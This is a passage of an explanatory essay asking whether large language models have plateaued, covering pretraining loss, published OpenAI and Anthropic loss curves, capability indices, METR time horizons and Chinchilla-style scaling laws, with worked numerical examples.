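# Have large language models plateaued, and what do the limits on learning simple concepts imply?

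## What do language models learn from, and what would count as a plateau?

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. They learn from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and for several years developers have improved them largely by training bigger models on more text with more computing power. Some researchers argue that this approach has reached diminishing returns. Some also argue that language models learn badly, needing far more examples of a simple rule than its simplicity would seem to require. Testing either claim requires knowing what the models learn from and which quantity is levelling off.

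### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Most leading companies keep the details of their models secret, so an open model makes a better illustration. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. The larger models in the family share a list of 250,624 tokens.

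A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn the text so far into a prediction. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token.

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. The training software then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and a good deal of machine-written text. Pretraining took most of the computation and gave the model most of its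 knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and the training software changes the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The K2 Team had its model act in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, while a separate program scored the outcome. Developers usually add some training on worked demonstrations. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it.

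Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. A model that works through a long multiplication line by line gets it right more often than one that must answer at once. The extra steps take computation each time someone uses the model, on top of the computation used in training.

"Computation", as a training cost, means the number of arithmetic operations that the training run performs. A common estimate for pretraining, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses, is

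operations ≈ 6 × (weights in use per token) × (training tokens).

Roughly two of the six operations are used to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the formula gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic estimates that a run with about half the pretraining computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, costs roughly $0.5 million on recent Nvidia chips.

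### Pretraining loss, worked through

Developers track pretraining with one number, the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in unseen text.

Suppose the unseen text begins "The train to Leeds" and goes on "left ten minutes late". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave the four continuing tokens these probabilities:

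| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| ten | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| minutes | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| late | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 5.545, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "ten" a probability of 0.25 and kept the probabilities of the other three tokens the same, the loss would drop to 1.213 and the perplexity to about 3.4.

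With logarithms to base 2, the same four tokens come to 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 bits. Ryan Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that this is also the least space needed to store those tokens for a reader who has the same model. Good prediction and good compression are the same thing, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor on a very large dataset. He proposes the measure as a common yardstick for the industry.

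Loss per token depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "minutes" into "min" and "utes". It gives "min" a probability of 0.5 and "utes" a probability close to 1, since hardly anything else could follow "min". The total loss is still 5.545, but it is now divided by five tokens, so the loss per token falls to 1.109 although the model predicts the sentence no better. This affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this distortion. The loss also depends on the test text, since code is easier to predict than conversation.

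Pretraining loss also does not capture the effects of the second stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss describes the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve science problems or write code. Chain of thought does not lower the loss either, according to an OpenAI statement that overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model can therefore become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

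### Four claims under one name

From here on, "plateau" means a lasting fall in the rate of improvement. One weak year is not enough, and progress can continue during a plateau. The definition does not specify what is improving or what the improvement is measured against, and people specify these in at least four ways.

Loss may fall less with each added unit of computation. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computation, predict this if developers keep using the same training recipe. But developers change their recipes, and Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation.

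A plateau could also mean that loss falls less each year. This is a separate question, because each year brings both larger budgets and better training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka would still like to see OpenAI's chart with computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That seems right, since a chart against dates can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets.

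Scores on tests of what models can do after both stages of training may rise less per year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one such score. Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

Finally, further gains in scores may add less practical value than earlier ones. A model could rise from the 90th to the 99th percentile on an exam without saving anyone an extra hour of work.

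The invented figures below, for one imaginary company, show how these claims come apart.

| Year | Training computation (units) | Loss | Capability score | Hours saved per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 110 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.80 | 125 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 145 | 5.5 |

Loss falls by 0.10 every year, so it has not plateaued over time. It has plateaued severely relative to computation, since the first 0.10 drop took 9 extra units and the last took 900. The capability score is rising faster each year, with gains of 10, then 15, then 20 points, but the hours saved grow by less each year, by 2, then 1, then half an hour. Someone could therefore truthfully claim or deny a plateau at this company, depending on the measure they chose.

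Real models have also become more capable with little change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds a similar pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It estimates that, at the same loss, a model's ECI capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. So capability scores could have kept rising even if loss had stopped falling, at least over those eighteen months.

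The link between scores and value can also run the opposite way from the table. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works through the arithmetic for a task made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

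At 98% accuracy per step, H is about 34 steps. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. The accuracy gain shrinks from one percentage point to half a point, but H doubles each time. If customers pay for finished tasks, the apparent slowdown on short test questions hides steady growth in what they would pay for. The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, so it does not exactly fit models that notice and repair their own errors.

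Even on a single measure, whether progress seems to be slowing can depend on the units. If a model's win rate against a given opponent rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, the gains shrink in percentage points but are equal in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Nobody has a natural unit of general capability, so it helps to look at several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three.

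### Improving without ever getting there

A separate claim is that language models will keep improving but never acquire certain abilities. Evidence of continued improvement does not refute this claim. The AI researcher François Chollet gave one argument for it in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument as saying that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can give a model skill without giving it any general ability to reason. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes is among those who doubt that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

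How much this matters depends on what AGI means. Here it means a system that can do, and learn to do, the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires mental abilities at least as broad and deep as those of an educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes all of these definitions, partly because human abilities are not fully general either. The difference between Hassabis and Chollet matters most here, because a system that had learned every human task from enormous amounts of data would meet Hassabis's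 definition but might do poorly by Chollet's.

### Concepts and sample efficiency

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised a game that illustrates efficient learning. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the experimenter thinks of a short computer program that answers "yes" or "no" to any whole number up to 100. The player sees a few numbers that get a "yes" and must work out which others would. When Tenenbaum's eight subjects had seen only the number 16, they thought many different numbers might get a "yes", but after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly chose the powers of two.

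The four examples don't logically require that answer. "Even numbers" also fits them all, as does "powers of two, except 32". But if the rule were "even numbers", and the examples came at random from the fifty even numbers up to 100, the chance that all four would be among the six powers of two is (6/50)⁴, or about 1 in 4,800. "Even numbers" is therefore still possible but unlikely. After the single example 16, by contrast, *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model from the Gureckis Lab, gives powers of four a probability of 33%, powers of two 16% and even numbers 2%.

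A concept here is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input. It is simple if it can be written in few bits in some fixed language. "Powers of two" is simple. "Powers of two, except 32" takes a little longer to write, and an arbitrary list of yes-or-no answers for the numbers 1 to 100 will usually take about 100 bits, one for each number. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Tenenbaum's subjects needed four, but they came to the game with years of schooling in arithmetic, and anyone who wants to compare people and models fairly has to decide whether to count that earlier learning.

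Sample efficiency matters to the debate because a learner that needs a great many examples can excel where text or scored practice is plentiful and still fail at a new job or a new field of research, where examples are scarce. If language models learn this way, their scores could keep rising for years without the models becoming AGI, meaning a system that can learn whatever a person can.

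## Has progress flattened?

Many people concluded in late 2024 that language models were levelling off. That November three news organisations reported within a week of each other that the leading companies were getting less out of bigger models than they had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some employees doubted that it was reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

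People took Sutskever's opinion seriously because he had co-founded OpenAI and had believed in scaling earlier and more firmly than almost anyone. That December, in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, he explained that computing power keeps growing, but companies will run out of new text because there is only one internet. His claim was only about pretraining, though it was easy to mistake for a forecast about AI as a whole. He expected progress to continue through other methods, such as machine-written training data and more computation when a model is used.

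OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it looked like proof that progress had flattened. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did far worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after releasing it.

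According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for monitoring training runs, OpenAI's researchers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They no longer trusted public benchmarks, because the training data for a model trained on much of the internet often includes the test questions or close variants of them. GPT-4.5 did well on the unseen code, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So making the model bigger had worked, but the result was too expensive to be a good product.

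GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users didn't see one. On the first day, a fault in the software that decides whether a question needs long reasoning made GPT-5 perform worse than intended. After complaints, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

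The disappointment with GPT-5 was partly due to timing. GPT-4 arrived almost three years after GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 arrived less than four months after o3, until then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. For anyone who had kept up with the releases in between, GPT-5 added only the last part of the improvement since GPT-4.

All of this evidence was indirect. People outside the companies based their arguments about pretraining on leaks, prices and first impressions, and almost none of them had seen the loss figures.

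### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The loss values below come from overfeed.news, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Bits needed to store 1,000 tokens |
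|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1,428 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1,313 |
| A recent model that produced major new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1,096 |

The "typical" probability is the geometric mean, which matches an average of logarithms. From GPT-4 to the recent model, it rose by seven percentage points, and the space needed to store the same code fell by about a sixth. These changes look small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics. Nobody can predict from theory which abilities should appear at which loss, so the size of a drop in loss is a poor guide to how much it matters.

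The timing of the drop caused more discussion than its size. The loss stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, except for the expensive GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore right about the models OpenAI sold that year and the next.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the figures. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model.

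That multiple is less reliable than the direction of the change. The fit has to estimate two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from at most 13 points. The first slope is also close to zero, so small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. With the later slope unchanged, an early slope of 0.039 a year would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give about 10. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR has since given the same range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

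A straight line also fits the early years poorly. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but GPT-4's loss alone was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Nearly all the progress in the "slow" period came from that one jump at its start, and the loss barely changed afterward.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss fell from 0.76 at 0.156 a year, it would reach that range in five or six months. That extrapolation is based on less than a year of data, and whether the fast rate can last depends on what caused it.

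### What could have bent the curve

Language models now do part of the work of building their successors. If that help has become large, it could keep the loss falling quickly or even make it fall faster. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new ideas for pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, arguing that publicly known events account for most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and a company's largest training runs usually take three or four months. That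 leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then use chips it already had for a few larger runs, perhaps with some overlapping. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The dates fit, and so does the steady growth of the industry's computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A sudden industry-wide glut of chips therefore can't explain the break at OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI must have changed its methods or how it used its chips.

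If gw is right, the fast rate reflects catching up and should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The average over the whole period would then be a better guide to the future. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026 averages 0.04 a year, nearly twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of its fast one. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast rate of 0.156 a year may be a better guide. Another year of figures should distinguish the two explanations, since only gw's implies a slowdown. At present gw's seems safer to rely on because it is based on things OpenAI is known to have done, though both causes could easily have worked together.

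Other objections concern the measurement. With GPT-4o, in 2024, OpenAI moved from a list of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Mowshowitz raises the worry that the published figures don't correct for the change. A longer list lets the model cover the same text in fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess. If the new list needs 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 did would show a loss of about 0.96 (0.91 / 0.95) instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change would hide up to 0.05 of real progress between GPT-4 and its successors, making the flat years look flatter than they were. But it couldn't produce a drop two years later, so it explains at most part of the contrast.

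Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how it was measured. One reason is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones, so they might have improved much more at predicting code than at predicting text in general.

Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight models, using web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and his estimate of how fast capability rises at a given loss hardly changed with the kind he used. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the makers of those models, and only OpenAI can run the same check on GPT-4 and GPT-6.2.

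The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, but every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them and mostly cancels out in comparisons. A small sample of one company's code could still favour newer models, for example if much of it uses a programming style that became common only recently. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. A drop this large would require a large error that appeared suddenly in early 2026.

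### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think it has fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. They attribute this partly to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Only the shape of each curve is informative. The loss values don't show which company is ahead, because the companies measured their models on different texts and split text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.8 on one text may be harder to reach than 0.7 on another.

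The shapes are still informative. If pretraining had hit a general limit in 2023, such as a shortage of text, Anthropic should have hit it too. Its loss kept falling, so OpenAI's standstill probably had causes inside OpenAI, including the decision to sell cheaper models than GPT-4.5. This fits gw's account and is evidence against reading the 2024 press reports as news about the whole field. However, two companies are a small sample, and it doesn't include Google, which Bloomberg had also named.

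### How a test that is too easy imitates a plateau

Test scores have a maximum that models are close to reaching, but loss has no such nearby limit. When models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers call it saturated, and it can no longer measure further progress.

Epoch AI deals with this by estimating two things together, how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve,

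score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Suppose that four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that progress is perfectly steady. With a set to 1, an easy benchmark (D = 0) and a hard one (D = 4) give these scores:

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
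|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Across the same four models, the gains on the easy benchmark shrink from 15 points to 7 to 3, which looks like a plateau. On the hard benchmark they grow from 7 to 15 to 23, so progress seems to be speeding up. Errors in the answer key exaggerate the apparent plateau. If the key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%, and improvement appears to end there.

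People who follow AI usually see the upper end of the curve, because they tend to watch well-known benchmarks, and most of those have been around for a while. Someone who picks only brand-new, very hard tests makes the opposite mistake of looking only at the lower end.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks of very different difficulty, and it shows no flattening. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, although their pretraining losses were about the same. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted. Scores rose 25 points in the roughly 19 months between o3 in April 2025 and Fable 5.2. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 16.6 that Epoch AI gives as the trend for the best models.

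The index began rising faster in 2024, just when the press was reporting a slowdown. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* estimates that the slope roughly doubled and attributes the change to OpenAI alone. OpenAI's first reasoning models put it ahead of the other companies, so for a while its own trend and the industry's were nearly the same. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

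This matters for the argument about AI speeding up its own development. Many people have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents now helping its engineers. nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, since agents were too weak in 2024. nostalgebraist also notes that the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before, as they would be if the industry had doubled its pace twice, rather than each company doubling its own pace once. The simpler explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up both companies by a similar amount, about a year apart. That is only a guess from sparse data, but it gives a reason to expect the current pace to hold rather than double again soon.

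The speed-up appears on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Models on that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration partly reflected which skills companies chose to train, and a benchmark index made up mostly of those skills will overstate how general the acceleration was.

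### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more concrete unit, hours of skilled human work. In the original report, the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards at about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

The fast trend has continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on 20 November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because the old tasks were becoming too easy for the models, as happens when a benchmark saturates.

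Some doublings of the horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the new fit, difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

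The speed-up that METR saw in 2024 may be partly an illusion, because the best models crossed the easy, flat stretch on their way to the one-hour mark of March 2025. Growth since then has taken place where the relation is close to a straight line, so the flat stretch can't explain its pace.

The human times are another weak point, because METR often has only a few people's attempts at a task, and sometimes no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could easily mean 12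 hours or 60.

ErnestScribbler could not test one remaining bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. Correcting this would make recent horizons longer and growth faster, so this bias would not support the claim that progress has flattened.

### Why the loss bends when the scores don't

OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index of capabilities shows one at that time. This is puzzling because, if better prediction makes a model more intelligent, a sudden improvement in prediction should be visible in both indices.

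METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an answer on 5 December 2026, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they use additional output as well as in their loss. One model gains a lot from writing ten pages of reasoning before it answers, while another repeats itself or loses track of its argument. Both capability indices let models write at length, so this skill raises their scores, but the loss doesn't reflect it.

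OpenAI's progress may have come from both better use of long output and lower loss, in different proportions at different times. As an invented example, suppose a capability score rose by 16 points in 2025 and again in 2026. Better use of long output contributed 14 of those points in 2025 and 5 in 2026, while lower loss contributed 2 and then 11. The score would rise steadily, but someone tracking only the loss would see little progress in 2025 and much more in 2026.

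The explanation requires the first source of progress to slow down at about the time the second speeds up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were independent, but they may not be, because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips, and those it puts into reinforcement learning are not available for pretraining. The scores may still bend later. Companies need time to build finished products on a new pretrained model, and less than a year is a short time to detect a change of slope in a noisy index. Kaplan's experience at Anthropic supports at least half of the METR account, since large-scale reinforcement learning there raised capability scores substantially and left the loss almost unchanged.

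### The four claims separately

The plateau that OpenAI's critics described was real if they meant a plateau in loss over time. It began with GPT-4 in 2023, ended in early 2026, and affected the models OpenAI sold rather than everything it could train. Anthropic doesn't seem to have had one. Ord's objection could mean that the recent drop in loss at OpenAI was smaller than it appears, but it gives no reason to think that loss has stopped falling.

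The published curves don't show whether loss has flattened against computation, because neither company said how much computation each model took. The best single piece of evidence is GPT-4.5, which achieved a lower loss than the models around it but at a price few customers would pay, as we would expect if the returns on a company's spending were diminishing. Scaling laws have predicted diminishing returns for years, provided developers keep the same training methods, so finding them is not evidence of a recent change.

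Stanford University's AI100 project convenes a panel of experts every few years to assess the field, and its latest panel was more pessimistic. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says the panel's report describes scaling as hitting limits. The panel finished its work before OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves, when most of the available evidence was from 2024 and 2025. Its judgement may well hold for returns on computation, but it is out of date as a description of progress over time.

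Capability scores have not plateaued on any of the main measures. The Epoch index sped up in 2024 and has not slowed since, and time horizons are still doubling in under four months. The strongest remaining doubt is whether these tests represent work in general, because WeirdML, the exception to this pattern, is a test that developers had less reason to train for. However, Kinniment and her colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score automatically, which are harder to target with reinforcement learning.

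Practical value is the hardest of the four to judge. The AI100 panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", and Constantin reports its observation that a single company, the chipmaker Nvidia, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in American shares in 2025. But whether an industry pays its way depends on its income relative to its spending, and it can fall short even while its products become more useful. If companies keep adding 2.5 times as much computing capacity each year as the year before, income has to grow at something like that rate to keep up. Ord has also argued that the cost of using AI for long tasks is rising, with some models now costing nearly as much per hour as a person. Finding a plateau in value would require measuring the same users' work across several generations of models.

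## Why do scaling laws predict diminishing returns from size and data?

A language model predicts text less well than it could for two reasons that money can fix. It may have too few weights to hold everything useful, and it may have seen too little text. The best-known scaling law has one term for each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

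L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as N and D grow.

Because the terms are added together, enlarging the model without adding text soon helps very little. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

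### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

The original constants, E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849, were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The new constants imply that developers should use about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Chinchilla had, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the old ones.

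To halve the reducible loss with the least computation, a developer has to halve both terms. A/N^a halves when N grows by a factor of 2^(1/a), and B/D^b halves when D grows by a factor of 2^(1/b). With the 2024 constants, those factors are 7.3 and 6.7. Computation is proportional to N × D, so it grows by a factor of 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49. With the original constants, it grows by a factor of 7.7 × 11.4, or about 88.

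Starting from Chinchilla, the 2024 constants give the following figures. Only the first row describes a model that somebody trained.

| | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| After one halving | 514 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.896 |
| After two | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.856 |
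| After three | 28 trillion | 412 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.837 |

The first 49-fold increase lowers the total loss by 4%, the next by 2% and the one after that by 1%. The loss never stops falling, but returns diminish because each step requires far more resources than the last and lowers the loss by less.

### How far to trust the numbers

These constants describe models from 2022 that are all small by today's standards. Newer work has changed the estimates and, in some cases, the formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a fit to 217 of the old runs, with exponents of 0.351 for size and 0.459 for data. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss would take about 33 times the computation.

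That fit also puts E at 1.905. Estimates of E from largely the same runs therefore range from 1.69 to 1.91, a wider gap than the total reducible loss of 0.16 implied by the 2024 constants for Chinchilla. So even for these old models, nobody knows how much further the loss could have fallen.

*Skaling* (2026) changes the formula by raising the two reducible terms, added together, to a further power k:

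L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

The new formula's extra exponent lets the benefit of more text depend on model size. On one set of training runs, the new formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds and the error in predicting longer training by more than half. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) likewise found that the older formula fitted badly when a model was very large or very small for its data, and that the new one predicted a 1.7-billion-weight model better. The extra exponent changes how much more size or data a halving takes, but returns still diminish.

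Researchers disagree about how well these laws predict the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula became less accurate the further it was extrapolated, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that judged laws built from small models unreliable. But Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of an openly released model, reports that a forecast the developers registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-weight model. The forecast used 300 times less computation than training the model. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI had earlier predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

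In each successful forecast, a team predicted its own next model, built in much the same way as its smaller ones. Such forecasts leave out what a new recipe can save. Magic's fiftyfold saving, for example, is worth about one halving at the 2024 exponents.

### Why rare concepts come last

A fitted formula doesn't explain why loss follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text requires a great many separate facts and skills, some constantly and most very rarely. These units, which the paper calls quanta, are called concepts here.

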